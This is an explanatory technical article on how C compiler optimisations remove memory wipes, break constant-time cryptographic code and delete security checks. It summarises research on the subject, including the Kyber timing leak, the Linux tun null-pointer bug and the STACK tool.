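|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | 15 | 9 | Flawed | Used plain `memset` |
| OpenVPN | 8 | 8 | Flawed | Its wiping macro was plain `memset` |
| Kerberos | 10 | 2 | Flawed | Used the weaker barrier, and plain `memset` in places |
| Libsodium | 0 | 0 | Flawed | Relied on weak linkage on some platforms |
| Tarsnap | 11 | 10 | Inconsistent | Used `memset` in its key-file code |
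| Libgcrypt | 2 | 2 | Inconsistent | Used `memset` in two places |
| Crypto++ | 1 | 1 | Inconsistent | Used `memset` in one place |
| Tor | 4 | 0 | Inconsistent | Used `memset` in several places |
| Bitcoin | 0 | 0 | Effective | |
| OpenSSH | 0 | 0 | Effective | |
| OpenSSL | 0 | 0 | Effective | |

Three of the eleven had a sound wiping function and used it everywhere. Four had a flawed one. The other four had a sound one, but their developers sometimes called `memset` instead, perhaps out of habit.

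Eight of the eleven projects failed, but Clang deleted wipes of secret data in only six of them, 32 times in all. Of the other two, Libsodium lost no wipes, because its developers didn't build it with link-time optimisation, and Tor lost four, none of which involved sensitive data. An attacker would need a separate bug to read the data left behind by any of the 32 deletions. Eight failures in eleven is a poor result for projects whose main business is security, but Yang and colleagues chose the projects by their own judgement, so it isn't an estimate for software generally.

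Most of the developers accepted the reports and fixed the code, although Tor and NSS hadn't done so by the time the paper appeared. Some already knew about the problem. OpenVPN had opened a ticket about it 12 days before Yang and colleagues got in touch, and Tarsnap had fixed its key-file code in July but hadn't yet put the fix in a stable release.

Three years after that paper, shqking (2020) reported in *compiler DSE pass would remove the memset, leading to memory disclosure vulnerability* that compilers could remove two wipes in the GNU C Library. One was directly below the comment "avoid leaving secret key in memory". The other was in the library's code for DES, an old encryption method.

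### A compiler that keeps likely wipes

A good wiping function doesn't help a programmer who forgets to call it, so Yang and colleagues also changed the compiler. Their version of Clang keeps a dead store if it looks like a wipe, which means that it meets three conditions:

- The program writes a constant value, such as zero.
- The number of bytes is also a constant.
- The compiler would otherwise delete the write because the variable is about to go out of scope unread.

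The compiler still deletes a write if a later one overwrites the same memory, since the later write destroys the secret. It can't distinguish passwords from other data, so it also keeps some unnecessary writes. Yang and colleagues didn't try to prove that the remaining deletions leak nothing, which is much harder than proving that they are correct.

Yang and colleagues measured the slowdown with the SPEC 2006 speed tests. Programs built with the modified compiler ran within 1% of the speed of normally optimised ones, which was no more than the variation between repeated runs. Turning off dead store elimination entirely changed speed by at most 1% on all but one test and at most 2% on that one. So speed is a weak argument for deleting wipes, at least in programs like these. The tests don't show how much dead store elimination helps other kinds of program, though, and the researchers note that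 some other passes work better once it has run.

The second condition looks too narrow. One of the deleted wipes in Kerberos clears a key whose length is known only at run time. Taken literally, the rule would let the compiler delete that wipe again. Relaxing the condition would presumably preserve the wipe, but also keep more useless writes.

### memset_explicit and the libraries that have it

The 2023 C standard, C23, includes `memset_explicit`, which came out of Ojeda's proposal. It takes the same three arguments as `memset`, so a programmer can switch to it by changing the function name. It belongs to the main library instead of an optional annex.

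According to the standard, the function's purpose is to make "sensitive information stored in the object inaccessible". A footnote adds that the program should always perform the write, whatever the optimiser does, but footnotes in the standard aren't binding. Read literally, the main text arguably requires very little, because no valid C program can read a buffer after its lifetime ends, so the information is inaccessible even if the compiler deletes the write.

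Library developers haven't read it that way. In *Implement `memset_explicit`*, a discussion among developers of LLVM's C library, a participant with notes from the standards committee's meetings said that a design is wrong if the optimiser can defeat it, but that details such as clearing the processor's caches were up to each library. When a contributor submitted a more elaborate version, Desaulniers (2024), in *[libc][c23] add memset_explicit (PR #83577)*, asked for just a `memset` and a compiler barrier at first, because the standard didn't require the rest.

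The GNU C Library, which most Linux systems use, added `memset_explicit` in version 2.43, announced on 23 January 2026 (Huettel, 2026, *The GNU C Library version 2.43 is now available*). A month later, *Check for memset_explicit() and explicit_memset()* (Eisentraut, 2026), a proposed change to the PostgreSQL database, listed FreeBSD 15 and NetBSD 11 as also having it. NetBSD had offered the same function under the name `explicit_memset` since version 7.0 (NetBSD, 2024, *memset_explicit(3)*). Android's C library has it from API level 34, according to OmniROM's copy of the change, *Add C23's memset_explicit()*.

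Eisentraut's list doesn't include Windows or macOS, and musl, a smaller C library for Linux, probably doesn't have memset_explicit yet. In *c23 memset_explicit()*, musl's maintainer, Felker (2025), wrote in June that he hadn't started merging the C23 additions, and none of the changes listed for musl from May to September 2026 adds the function. Programmers may also miss it where it exists, because the Linux man-pages entry *memset_explicit(3)* (2026), dated August, still describes it as missing from the GNU C Library.

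These libraries use the same tricks that Yang and colleagues tested. The function in the GNU C Library's *memset_explicit.c* is a plain `memset` followed by a memory barrier that isn't given the buffer's address, a form that could fail with Clang. FreeBSD added a weak hook "to confuse LTO inlining", although link-time optimisation (LTO) can defeat such hooks. Neither choice is likely to matter for most programs, because they load the C library when they start. A program would have less protection if it included the library's code and the two were optimised together.

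### Copies that a wipe misses

Even a wipe that survives optimisation clears only the memory passed to it, and copies of the secret may remain elsewhere. In the manual for Gnulib, a collection of portable library code, the *memset_explicit* page calls the function "an approximation to what is needed" and says that proper erasure requires support from levels below C. In 2002, Weimer similarly called even correct wiping a very weak form of protection.

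Some of the copies are in processor registers. A program has to load a key into registers to calculate with it, and clearing the key's memory doesn't clear the registers. When the compiler runs out of registers, it saves the value of one to the stack and reloads it later, which is called spilling. That stack slot has no name in the source code, so the programmer can't pass its address to `memset_explicit`. Passing a secret to another function as an argument can also leave a copy on the stack.

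Trying to wipe a small variable can create another copy of it. The wiping function needs an address to write to, so the compiler may have to put in memory a value that would otherwise have stayed in a register. The function then clears that address but not the register or any slot that held the value earlier.

OpenSSH's code for SHA-1, which computes a short fingerprint of data, ends by setting five working variables to zero. Clang keeps all five in registers, so these assignments disappear before dead store elimination runs, and Yang and colleagues' tool didn't count them. They argued that such losses matter less because the data isn't in memory, but conceded that the compiler could spill the registers to memory.

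musl's password-hashing code deals with this indirectly. After hashing the real password, it runs the same function again on a test password and compares the result with a known answer. This checks that the code works. It should also overwrite what the first run left behind, because the second run uses the same registers and the same part of the stack. However, it takes a second full computation, and nothing in C guarantees that the two runs will use the same places.

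Function inlining can keep a secret in memory longer. When a compiler inlines a function, it copies the function's code into the caller instead of making a call. D'Silva and colleagues describe a function, `getPWHash`, that reads a password into a local array and returns only its hash, and a longer function, `compute`, that calls it. Without inlining, `getPWHash` has its own area of the stack, which the program releases when the function returns. The next function that `compute` calls will probably reuse that space and overwrite some of the password.

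After inlining, the array may stay in the stack frame of `compute` until `compute` finishes, which could be much later. Calls that `compute` makes in the meantime use other parts of the stack and don't overwrite the array. If an auditor approved `getPWHash` because its secrets were gone soon after it returned, that reasoning no longer holds for the compiled program.

Code motion, which changes the order of operations, can store a secret in runs where the source program would not. In another example from D'Silva and colleagues, a program stores a secret value in a variable only if it is running with special privileges. If the compiler predicts that most runs will be privileged, it may store the secret first, then test for privileges and replace the value with zero if they are missing. The variable still ends up with the right value, but an unprivileged run briefly holds the secret.

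The compiler decides where these copies go, and the programmer can't see them in the source code. Yang and colleagues considered letting programmers mark a variable as secret, so that the compiler could clear it and its spilled copies automatically. They chose to preserve existing wipes instead because that works on old programs without source changes.

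## Code written to take the same time for every secret

Wiping protects a secret after a program has finished with it, but the program can also leak the secret while using it if its running time depends on the secret's value. Programmers guard against this with constant-time code, whose branches, memory addresses and variable-time instructions don't depend on secrets. Pornin (2025) points out in *Constant-Time Code* that the name is misleading, because the running time may vary as long as nobody can learn anything secret from it.

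The as-if rule doesn't cover running time, so a compiler may turn constant-time code into code whose timing depends on a key. Researchers have found GCC and Clang doing this to well-known encryption libraries, including one with formally verified source code.

### How running time gives away a key

Some encryption methods raise a number g to a secret power x and keep the remainder after dividing by another number. Pornin describes a standard way to do this that goes through the bits of x from highest to lowest. It starts with r = 1 and, at each bit, replaces r with r² if the bit is 0 or g × r² if the bit is 1.

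A simple program that raises g to a secret exponent squares once for each bit of the exponent and multiplies by g only when the bit is 1. Suppose a squaring and a multiplication take one microsecond each. For the exponent 1011 (in binary), the program does four squarings and three multiplications, which takes 7 microseconds. For 1000, it does four squarings and one multiplication, which takes 5 microseconds. Someone who times the whole calculation learns how many 1s the exponent contains, and someone who can time each step learns the exponent itself.

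A program can also leak a secret through the memory addresses it reads. A processor keeps copies of recently used memory in a cache, which it can read much faster than main memory. If a program uses a secret to choose which table entry to read, that entry ends up in the cache, and another program on the same processor can work out roughly which entry it was by timing its own reads. Branches leave similar traces in the branch predictor, the part of a processor that guesses which way a branch will go.

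The attacker can be far from the machine. Pornin gives the example of two virtual machines that share a computer in a data centre, with the attacker working from another continent. One measurement usually reveals very little, so attackers take many and combine them statistically.

To make the exponentiation constant-time, a programmer writes code that computes both r² and g × r² at every bit and then uses the bit to select one. The selection can't use an `if`, since that would bring back the secret-dependent branch.

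### Selecting without a branch

The usual solution is a mask, a number whose bits are all copies of the secret bit. If x and y are the two candidates, the program computes:

result = (x & mask) | (y & ~mask)

The operator `~` flips every bit of a number, and `|` produces a 1 wherever at least one of its two inputs has a 1. With four-bit numbers, let x be 12 (1100 in binary) and y be 10 (1010):

| Secret bit | mask | x & mask | y & ~mask | Result |
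|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1111 | 1100 | 0000 | 1100, or 12 |
| 0 | 0000 | 0000 | 1010 | 1010, or 10 |

The program performs the same operations in both cases and reads both x and y. Making the mask doesn't require a branch either. Computers normally represent −1 as a row of 1s, so the program can make the mask by negating the secret bit.

### How LLVM turns the mask back into a branch

Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bad*, traced what LLVM does with such code. One of its passes, InstCombine, simplifies arithmetic by matching it against a large set of patterns. It recognises that the masking operations amount to a choice between two values, and replaces them all with a single IR instruction:

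```llvm
%result = select i1 %bit, i32 %x, i32 %y
```

This means "x if the bit is 1, otherwise y". Nothing has leaked yet, because `select` doesn't specify how the processor should make the choice. LLVM leaves that to the back end, since the best method depends on the processor. The back end may produce:

- **A conditional move.** On x86-64, the processor type in most PCs and servers, the instruction `cmov` either copies one value over another or leaves it alone, and takes the same time in both cases.
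- **A branch.** The program jumps over some instructions if the bit has one value and runs them if it has the other.
- **A load from a selected address.** If x and y are in memory, the back end may select one of their *addresses* and then read only that one. The program has no secret-dependent branch, but the cache shows which value it read.

Sometimes the back end undoes the change and restores the plain arithmetic. Either way, the result is 12 or 10, as it should be.

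Schneider and colleagues found both kinds of leak in one function of HACL*, the library with verified source code. The function selects between two numbers in elliptic-curve cryptography. For 32-bit Arm and MIPS processors, LLVM 14 and 15 selected an address and loaded from it when optimising for size. For RISC-V and 32-bit x86, LLVM 13 to 15 produced branches at every optimisation level except "none". The proof about HACL* was correct but didn't cover what an ordinary compiler would do afterwards.

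Simon, Chisnall and Anderson had already shown in 2018 that compilers could break the constant timing of small selection functions. Geimer and Maurice (2025) recompiled those functions for 64-bit x86 in *Fun with flags* and found no leak. The earlier leaks came from LLVM's back end for 32-bit x86, which had no conditional move to use. Whether the same C code leaks can therefore depend on the processor it is compiled for.

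Schneider and colleagues also describe two kinds of leak that don't involve selection. One is the arithmetic shortcut. Botan, another encryption library, multiplies a constant by a secret bit and combines the product with a second number using XOR, which changes nothing if the product is zero. For RISC-V, LLVM 15 inserted a branch that skips the XOR in that case. XOR is one of the fastest operations a processor can do, so the branch probably made the code slower as well as less secure. GCC did something similar to Botan's 128-bit addition on MIPS and 32-bit x86, even with optimisation turned off.

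The other arises when an `if` tests several conditions at once. LLVM sometimes splits them into separate branches, and an attacker can then learn which of the conditions were true. The team saw this only rarely in BoringSSL, Google's encryption library.

### Reordering in the strict sense

Reordering alone can also break a protection, as in the code-motion example from D'Silva and colleagues, where the compiler stores a secret before the test for privileges. In outline:

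```c
// As written
int s = 0;
if (privileged)
    s = SECRET;

// After code motion
int s = SECRET;
if (!privileged)
    s = 0;
```

An attacker who could stop an unprivileged run of the second version between the assignment and the test might read the secret. No valid C program can observe `s` in that interval, so the as-if rule allows the change. The GCC bug that moved a division ahead of the test for zero was also a reordering of this kind, but it caused a crash instead of a leak.

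Most of the timing leaks that researchers have measured come from passes that recognise a pattern, such as InstCombine, and from steps that rewrite control flow (the set of paths a program can take), not from reordering alone. In the masked selection, the compiler replaces several operations with one and then replaces that one with a branch. A rule against moving anything ahead of a privilege check would have prevented the code-motion example but none of the leaks in HACL*.

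### A survey of eight libraries

Schneider and colleagues tested how often this happens in real libraries. In the 2025 version of their study, they compiled eight encryption libraries, as they stood in March 2023, with nine versions of GCC and 14 of LLVM, at up to seven optimisation levels, for six types of processor. Of the 6,608 combinations, 5,716 produced a working program.

They then ran the programs in an emulator, software that imitates a processor, and recorded which instructions ran and which memory addresses the programs used. Constant time is a hyperproperty, so a single recording can't show whether the code has it. They made eight recordings for each algorithm with different keys and kept everything else the same, including the random numbers, so any difference between the recordings had to come from the key.

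They found at least one secret-dependent branch in 429 of the 5,716 programs (7.5%) and at least one secret-dependent memory access in 368 (6.4%). Some programs had both, so the share with either is between 7.5% and 13.9%. The affected libraries were BearSSL, BoringSSL, Botan, HACL* and Libsodium. The team found no leaks in OpenSSL, WolfSSL or MbedTLS, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because the study left out code that uses blinding, which disguises the secret with random numbers, and those three libraries use blinding to protect RSA and the common P-256 curve. In the other libraries, most of the leaks were in RSA and elliptic-curve code.

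These percentages don't measure how much of the software in use is affected. The sample counts a ten-year-old compiler the same as a recent one. It also includes processors that few people use, and the leaks were more common on MIPS, RISC-V and 32-bit x86 than on x86-64 or 64-bit Arm. On the other hand, the method misses some leaks. Eight recordings may not trigger a rare case, and the team didn't look for instructions whose own timing varies. Once two recordings take different paths, the tool also reports nothing more until the paths rejoin.

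The study also reports 13,341 "issues". This total counts every place where the tool flagged a problem, added up over all compilers, settings and processors. If a compiler inlines a leaky function in 50 places, the leak counts 50 times, and it counts again for every compiler version that does the same. The RSA code in HACL* and the Curve25519 code in Botan account for 88% of the total. On MIPS, the team found the same issues in Botan's Curve25519 code more than 100 times in every test. Five other Botan algorithms have exactly 26 issues each, which suggests that they share a faulty piece of code. The study doesn't give the number of distinct faults, but it must be far smaller than 13,341.

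The team also did not try to exploit the leaks. Some might reveal a whole key, others a single bit or nothing useful. The team argued that no leaks should exist if the programming rules worked, and that attacks tend to improve.

Perhaps the most worrying result involved a widely copied routine for Poly1305, a method of authenticating messages. The routine uses masks, and no compiler introduced a leak into the original version. But when the team made small, harmless-looking changes, such as moving the selection into its own function, compilers began to introduce leaks. The team found no way to tell from the source code whether a given pattern was safe.

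### Which passes are responsible

Schneider and colleagues traced many of the leaks to InstCombine, and found that their number jumped from LLVM 12 onwards, when the pass became more aggressive. Geimer and Maurice agreed that InstCombine undoes the masks, but pointed out that a `select` is still constant-time if the back end turns it into a conditional move, and they wanted to know what prevents the back end from doing so.

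They compiled a set of encryption functions and small known problem cases with LLVM 12 and 18 and GCC 9 and 13. They ran each program with 16 random secrets, then matched each leak to a line of source code so that inlined copies counted only once. If a leak appeared in only one version's output, the compiler must have introduced it. They examined those cases one compiler pass at a time.

Their most instructive case is a loop from BearSSL's RSA code, which reads one entry of a table without revealing which one. It goes through every entry, and for each it computes a mask that is all 1s if the entry is the wanted one and all 0s otherwise. An inner loop then combines every word of the entry with the mask. InstCombine turns the masking into a `select` inside the inner loop, and after that three steps can each produce a branch:

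1. **Loop unswitching** moves a test out of a loop if its answer stays the same throughout. The mask doesn't change during the inner loop, so LLVM tests it once beforehand and makes two copies of the loop. The copy for unwanted entries does nothing, so LLVM deletes it. The program now skips the inner loop for every entry except the secret one.
2. **Loop vectorisation** handles several values with one instruction. If unswitching is off, LLVM vectorises the inner loop, but x86 has no conditional move for groups of values, and the back end uses a branch.
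3. **Conditional-move conversion** (cmov conversion) replaces a `cmov` with a branch where LLVM estimates that this would be faster. It does so in what remains of the loop even if the other two are off.

The compiled code was constant-time only when Geimer and Maurice had disabled all three.

BearSSL's code for ECDSA, a signature method, contains a very similar loop that didn't leak when LLVM unrolled the inner loop. A later vectorising step turned the `select` back into the original masking. When the researchers switched off unrolling, the leak returned. So turning off an optimisation can also break constant-time code, and the safe combination of optimisations isn't easy to guess.

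GCC introduced fewer leaks because it simplifies masks less often. The leaks found in its output came from C's conditional operator, `a ? b : c`, which GCC first treats as a branch and normally converts to branch-free code later. Loop unswitching, jump threading (which merges branches with overlapping conditions) and path splitting (which copies the end of a loop into both sides of a branch) can prevent this conversion by rearranging the code.

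Compiler options can switch all of these off, though some of the LLVM ones are undocumented. With them set, every leak that the compilers had added to constant-time source code in the test set disappeared. The average loss of speed was small:

| Compiler and setting | BearSSL | MbedTLS |
|---|---|---|
| LLVM 18, all three steps off | 3.30% | 0.71% |
| LLVM 18, vectorisation left on | 0.80% | 0.77% |
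| GCC 13, its three passes off | 0.43% | 1.14% |

Geimer and Maurice called this slowdown negligible, but for BearSSL with all three steps off, the standard deviation was 8.22 percentage points, so some operations probably slowed down by much more than the average of 3.30%. The result also applies only to 64-bit x86, where the back end can fall back on a conditional move. The researchers found the passes by hand and may have missed others. Even so, developers can apply this fix without changing their code, whereas few of them use the version of CompCert that has been proved to preserve constant time.

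### The Kyber key recovery

One leak introduced by a compiler has led to a demonstrated attack. Kyber is a method for agreeing on a shared secret key, designed to withstand quantum computers. In the C code, its function `poly_frommsg` uses a mask to turn each message bit into a number, 0 for a 0 bit and 1665 for a 1 bit.

A proposal to LLVM's developers, *[RFC] Constant-Time Coding Support*, reproduces the code from a 2024 write-up by the researcher Antoon Purnal, along with Clang's compiled output. The compiled loop tests a bit of the message and, if the bit is 0, jumps past the instruction that loads 1665, so its timing depends on the message. Geimer and Maurice traced the branch to cmov conversion and found that LLVM 12 didn't produce the branch.

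Purnal showed that an attacker could use this leak, which exposes the message, to recover the private key. To check that a ciphertext is genuine, the recipient decrypts it and then encrypts the resulting message again, which runs `poly_frommsg`. An attacker can craft ciphertexts so that a bit of that message depends on part of the private key. By timing the recipient's responses to many of these ciphertexts, the attacker can recover the key a little at a time.

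The Kyber case shows that these leaks can matter in practice. The others may not be as serious, because to exploit a leak, an attacker needs a way to connect the leaked bit to the key and a timing difference large enough to measure.

### Asking the compiler for a constant-time selection

All the tricks so far try to stop the compiler from recognising a selection. The security company Trail of Bits proposed letting the programmer request one openly. In Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code*, its developers describe an intrinsic, an operation that looks like a function call but has a meaning built into the compiler:

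```c
result = __builtin_ct_select(condition, a, b);
```

Clang translates this into an IR operation, `llvm.ct.select`, which no pass may turn into a branch or a secret-dependent load. The back end uses a conditional move on x86-64, its equivalent on 64-bit Arm, and masks on other processors. A commit to add the operation to LLVM gives the general formula as F ^ ((T ^ F) & mask), where `^` is XOR and T and F are the values for true and false. If T is 1100 and F is 1010 in binary, T ^ F is 0110. A mask of 1111 then produces T, and a mask of 0000 produces F.

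Simon and Chisnall had proposed a similar intrinsic, `__builtin_ct_choose`, in 2018, but LLVM never adopted it. Friedman (2025) reviewed the code for the new proposal, *Add __builtin_ct_select for constant-time selection*, and wrote that he was "still generally skeptical of this approach".

Tatham (2025), in *[llvm] [ConstantTime][LLVM] Add llvm.ct.select intrinsic with generic SelectionDAG lowering (PR #166702)*, noted that on some processors the guarantee holds only with a particular setting switched on. An earlier proposal, *[RFC] Constant Time Execution Guarantees in LLVM*, warned that a selection intrinsic isn't enough, because compilers also introduce branches for comparisons such as `x < y`. Trail of Bits plans further intrinsics for other operations. Existing code won't benefit until someone rewrites it to use the intrinsics.

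Accounts conflict on whether LLVM already has the intrinsic. In November 2025, Privacy Guides' *Trail of Bits Adds Constant Time Support to LLVM, Bolstering Encryption Security* reported that Trail of Bits had added it. Of two summaries on the site Note, *Constant-time support lands in LLVM* gives the release as LLVM 21, and *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* gives it as LLVM 22. The developers wrote only that the changes were under review and would go into a future release.

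The later record supports the developers' account. On 22 May 2026, Alexandre (2026), in *[llvm-branch-commits] [clang] [llvm] [ConstantTime] Native ct.select support for ARM64 (PR #166706)*, was still submitting revised code. A code-browsing site lists the commit with the general formula but doesn't show whether the project has merged it. Neither the release notes for LLVM 23.1.0 nor the draft notes for LLVM 24 mention the intrinsic, though the draft notes list several other new ones. Release notes can be incomplete, but probably no LLVM release includes the intrinsic yet.

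### Pornin's case that the discipline is failing

Pornin, who works at the security company NCC Group, thinks that constant-time programming in portable source code will eventually fail. His main example is a function based on BearSSL code from around 2015, which copies one array over another if a secret value x isn't zero. To hide the comparison with zero, the code builds its mask from `x | -x`, whose highest bit is 1 for every x except 0. This used to work, but Clang 18 recognises the comparison, and also that the whole loop either copies the array or does nothing, so the compiled function tests x and either returns at once or calls the standard copying routine.

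Pornin doesn't regard this as a defect in Clang, because people want a compiler to find such shortcuts. The programmer needs it to analyse the code well enough to make it fast, but not well enough to find the fastest version. Pornin wrote a more obscure mask, which relies on the fact that the fourth power of a whole number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5, unless the number is a multiple of 5. Clang 18 doesn't find a shortcut for this mask. But the calculation starts from a number that can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3, so a future compiler could find one by trying all four values.

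Another defence is a piece of empty assembly code, like the memory barriers that protect wipes. The programmer declares that the assembly code may change x, so the compiler can't use earlier information about x's value to optimise the code that follows. Pornin called this fragile because it works only while compilers don't examine the assembly code. He believed that GCC and Clang don't, but a participant in the discussion of *[RFC] Constant-Time Coding Support* said that LLVM has been able to do so since about 2010 and sometimes replaces the assembly code on x86.

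Writing everything in assembly avoids the C compiler, but Pornin argued that this will eventually fail too. Some programs run through a just-in-time compiler, which translates code as the program runs and can adapt it to the data. If a program uses the same key repeatedly, the compiler might treat the key as a constant and generate code specific to it. Some Nvidia processors have even contained such a compiler, which rewrites frequently used machine code in an undocumented internal form that programmers can't inspect. Reliable constant-time code would need timing guarantees from every layer between the source code and the chip, and Pornin doubted that the companies involved would cooperate, because they keep their designs secret for commercial reasons.

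If a few passes cause most of the leaks, as Geimer and Maurice's results suggest, developers can switch those passes off instead of devising ever more obscure masks. An intrinsic would go further, because the programmer would no longer have to hide anything from the compiler. Testing also seems to help. Libsodium's developers test it on more than 20 platforms, and it accounted for only 2 of the 13,341 issues. However, it is the smallest of the eight libraries and doesn't include the P-256 curve, which caused problems in other libraries.

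This reply doesn't deal with the hardware, but Pornin's own paper partly does. Intel and Arm have introduced processor modes, called DOIT and DIT respectively, in which certain instructions take the same time whatever values they work on. Pornin called these modes exceptions to the general lack of cooperation, and wanted more of them. They aren't yet easy to rely on, because only the operating system can switch on DOIT, and in early 2025 most Arm processors apart from Apple's didn't support DIT.

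The disagreement is therefore narrower than it first appears. Pornin still advises libraries to follow constant-time rules as far as they can, since many attackers can't measure a difference of a dozen processor cycles. He also accepts that the method works for hand-written assembly on a simple, known chip. His argument is strongest against the hope that one C file will be safe with any compiler on any processor, and the survey of eight libraries supports him on this point. Schneider and colleagues recommend that each library release come with a list of the processors, operating systems, compilers and options its developers have tested.

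## Security checks that the optimiser deletes

The code that wiped keys and masked secret bits was valid C, but many security checks test whether the program has already done something that C leaves undefined, such as overflowing an integer. A compiler may assume that this never happens, so it may delete the check. These deletions are the largest group in Xu and colleagues' collection, accounting for 60 of the 122 bugs.

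### Reasoning from undefined behaviour

Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues (2013), in *Towards Optimization-Safe Systems*, spelled out the rule. A compiler may replace one piece of code with another if at least one of these holds for every input:

- Both versions produce the same result without undefined behaviour.
- The original version runs into undefined behaviour, in which case it doesn't matter what the new one does.

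The check `x + 100 < x`, where x is a signed integer, closely resembles the one in felix-gcc's bug report. On most processors a sum that is too large wraps around to a negative number, so the programmer expects the test to be true when x is close to the maximum. But if x + 100 fits in the type, it is larger than x and the test is false. If it doesn't fit, the behaviour is undefined, and the compiler may treat the test as false in that case too. It can therefore delete the test together with the code that it guards.

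D’Silva and colleagues give an example in which the deletion is dangerous. In a slightly altered form, this function reserves memory for a list of integers:

```c
int *alloc(int nrelems) {
    int size = nrelems * 4;    // 4 bytes per integer
    if (size < nrelems)
        exit(1);
    return malloc(size);
}
```

`malloc` reserves the given number of bytes. The `if` is there to catch a multiplication that has wrapped around:

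| `nrelems` | True product | `size` after wrapping to 32 bits | With the check | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 40 | Reserves 40 bytes | Reserves 40 bytes |
| 1,073,741,825 | 4,294,967,300 | 4 | Exits | Reserves 4 bytes |

In the second case, the caller gets memory for one integer but uses it as a list of more than a billion. When it writes the second entry, it overwrites memory that belongs to something else.

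D'Silva and colleagues say that the compiler removes the whole check, both the `if` line and the `exit(1)` below it. It can do this only if it knows that `nrelems` isn't negative. Otherwise, it may reduce the test to `nrelems < 0`, because without overflow, four times a number is smaller than the number only when the number is negative. The dangerous value gets through either way. Wang and colleagues found that GCC and Clang made the same kind of reduction in FFmpeg, a video library, which let a malicious file make the program read past the end of a buffer.

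The original listing has `sizeof(int)` where the version above has 4. In C, `sizeof` gives an unsigned number, and unsigned arithmetic has no undefined overflow, so the compiler would have no grounds for deleting the check. The check can also miss an overflow even when the compiler keeps it. For 1,500,000,000 entries, `size` wraps around to 1,705,032,704, which is larger than `nrelems`, so the program continues with less than a third of the memory it needs.

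### The missing null check in Linux

The best-known case comes from the Linux kernel's code for tun, a virtual network device. In outline, the function began like this:

```c
struct sock *sk = tun->sk;
if (!tun)
    return POLLERR;
```

Here `tun` is a pointer, the memory address of a record that describes the device. A null pointer (address zero on Linux) means there is no such record. The first line reads a field of the record and the next two return an error if the pointer is null, but the programmer should have put the check first.

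This was normally a mild bug, because the kernel forbids access to the memory at address zero, so the first line would stop the process that triggered it. However, an attacker could sometimes map their own memory at that address. The read then succeeded, and the check after it should have caught the null pointer. But reading through a null pointer is undefined behaviour, so GCC had inferred from the first line that `tun` wasn't null and removed the check. The kernel then wrote to an address that it took from the attacker's memory.

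MITRE's *CVE-2009-1897* (2009), an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, covers only Linux kernel versions 2.6.30 and 2.6.30.1, and only when they are compiled without the GCC option `-fno-delete-null-pointer-checks`. The flaw could let a local user gain privileges. In comments published by SANS, a security training company, the exploit's writer said that the kernel's developers had already fixed the misplaced read, but that nobody had understood what it meant for security. He also explained that he could get memory at address zero because the default policies of SELinux, a security add-on, overrode the Linux setting meant to prevent this.

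Four years earlier, people on the kernel mailing list had argued about almost the same situation. Jakub Jelinek defended GCC by citing the C standard, which guarantees that a null pointer never equals the address of a real object. Moffett (2005), in *Re: Not a GCC bug*, replied that his system let him place memory at address zero, so its compiler should handle that. He also claimed, wrongly, that the standard lets each implementation decide what happens when a program reads through a null pointer, but the attack on tun relied on the mismatch he described.

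The problem also occurs outside old kernels. Xu and colleagues cite a team at the 2020 Tianfu Cup hacking contest that exploited a deleted null check to escape the Chrome browser's sandbox, which is supposed to contain malicious code.

### What STACK found

Wang and colleagues call code of this kind unstable, and built a tool named STACK to find it. STACK simplifies each function twice, first without using the rules on undefined behaviour and then with them, and reports any code that disappears only the second time. To decide whether a statement e can go, it looks for an input x that satisfies

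R(x) ∧ Δ(x)

R(x) means that the program reaches e on input x, and Δ(x) means that x triggers no undefined behaviour. If no input satisfies both, a compiler may delete e. For the line `return POLLERR` in the tun code, R(x) holds only if `tun` is null and Δ(x) holds only if it is not, so no input satisfies both.

Between July 2012 and March 2013, Wang and colleagues used STACK to find 160 new bugs, all of which the programs' developers confirmed and fixed. The Linux kernel had 32 of them. The most common cause, reading through a null pointer, accounted for 44. Not all of the 160 were checks that a compiler had already deleted. Some of the code caused problems even without optimisation, and some was a "time bomb", meaning code that STACK could remove but that none of the compilers the team tested removed.

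One of the bugs was in Postgres, a widely used database. A signed 64-bit integer ranges from −2⁶³ to 2⁶³ − 1, so dividing −2⁶³ by −1 overflows. Postgres did the division first and then checked the result for overflow. On x86-64 processors the division itself halts the program, so anyone who could send the database a query could crash it. The developers had tried this division in 2006 and thought it was fine, probably because they tested on a 32-bit processor, where it wraps around.

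Wang and colleagues sent the developers a fix that compared the dividend with −2⁶³ and the divisor with −1 before dividing. The developers preferred their own test, which checks whether negating a number changes its sign. STACK flagged that test too, because negating −2⁶³ is also undefined.

The team also ran STACK on 8,575 packages of C and C++ code from Debian, a version of Linux, and it reported unstable code in 3,471 of them (40%). These packages do not necessarily have security holes, because a compiler may never delete the code in question and some of the checks were useless anyway. Of 68 reports for Postgres, 4 concerned useless checks and 26 were "time bombs", code that compilers did not yet delete but might in future. STACK also missed three of ten known examples.

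A newer version of a compiler can delete a security check that an older version kept. Wang and colleagues tried six typical checks on 16 compiler versions, and every version deleted at least one. GCC 2.95.3, from 2001, deleted one of the six, while GCC 4.8.1, from 2013, deleted five.

### Checks that the compiler adds itself

Programmers can also have the compiler insert checks by turning on a sanitizer, a compiler option that makes a program stop and print a report when a certain kind of fault occurs. Developers use sanitizers mainly for testing. AddressSanitizer catches bad memory accesses, MemorySanitizer catches the use of uninitialised values, and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer catches signed overflow and similar faults.

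In *Don't Look UB*, Isemann, Giuffrida and colleagues (2023) tested whether optimisation interferes with sanitizer reports. They generated random programs, compiled each with and without optimisation, and looked for faults that the sanitizers reported only in the unoptimised version. After about 100,000 hours of processor time, they found 17 optimisations in Clang that suppress reports. A shorter search found five in GCC, all of which Clang also has.

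Usually the optimiser removes the fault before the sanitizer can check for it. Suppose a program has a serious bug where it writes 4 to a block of memory after releasing it, then reads the value back and returns it. Clang's optimiser replaces the read with the number 4 and then deletes the write as a dead store. AddressSanitizer adds its checks to memory accesses only after these optimisations, and by then neither access exists.

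The optimised program is harmless in this state, but the bug is still in the source code and can reappear in the compiled program when somebody changes the compiler or the optimisation level, or adds a line that prints a debugging message. Isemann and colleagues found 19 such hidden bugs in real software, including one that had been in the video library libmpeg2 for about seven years. Ten of the 19 were memory leaks (failures to release memory), which are generally less dangerous than the others.

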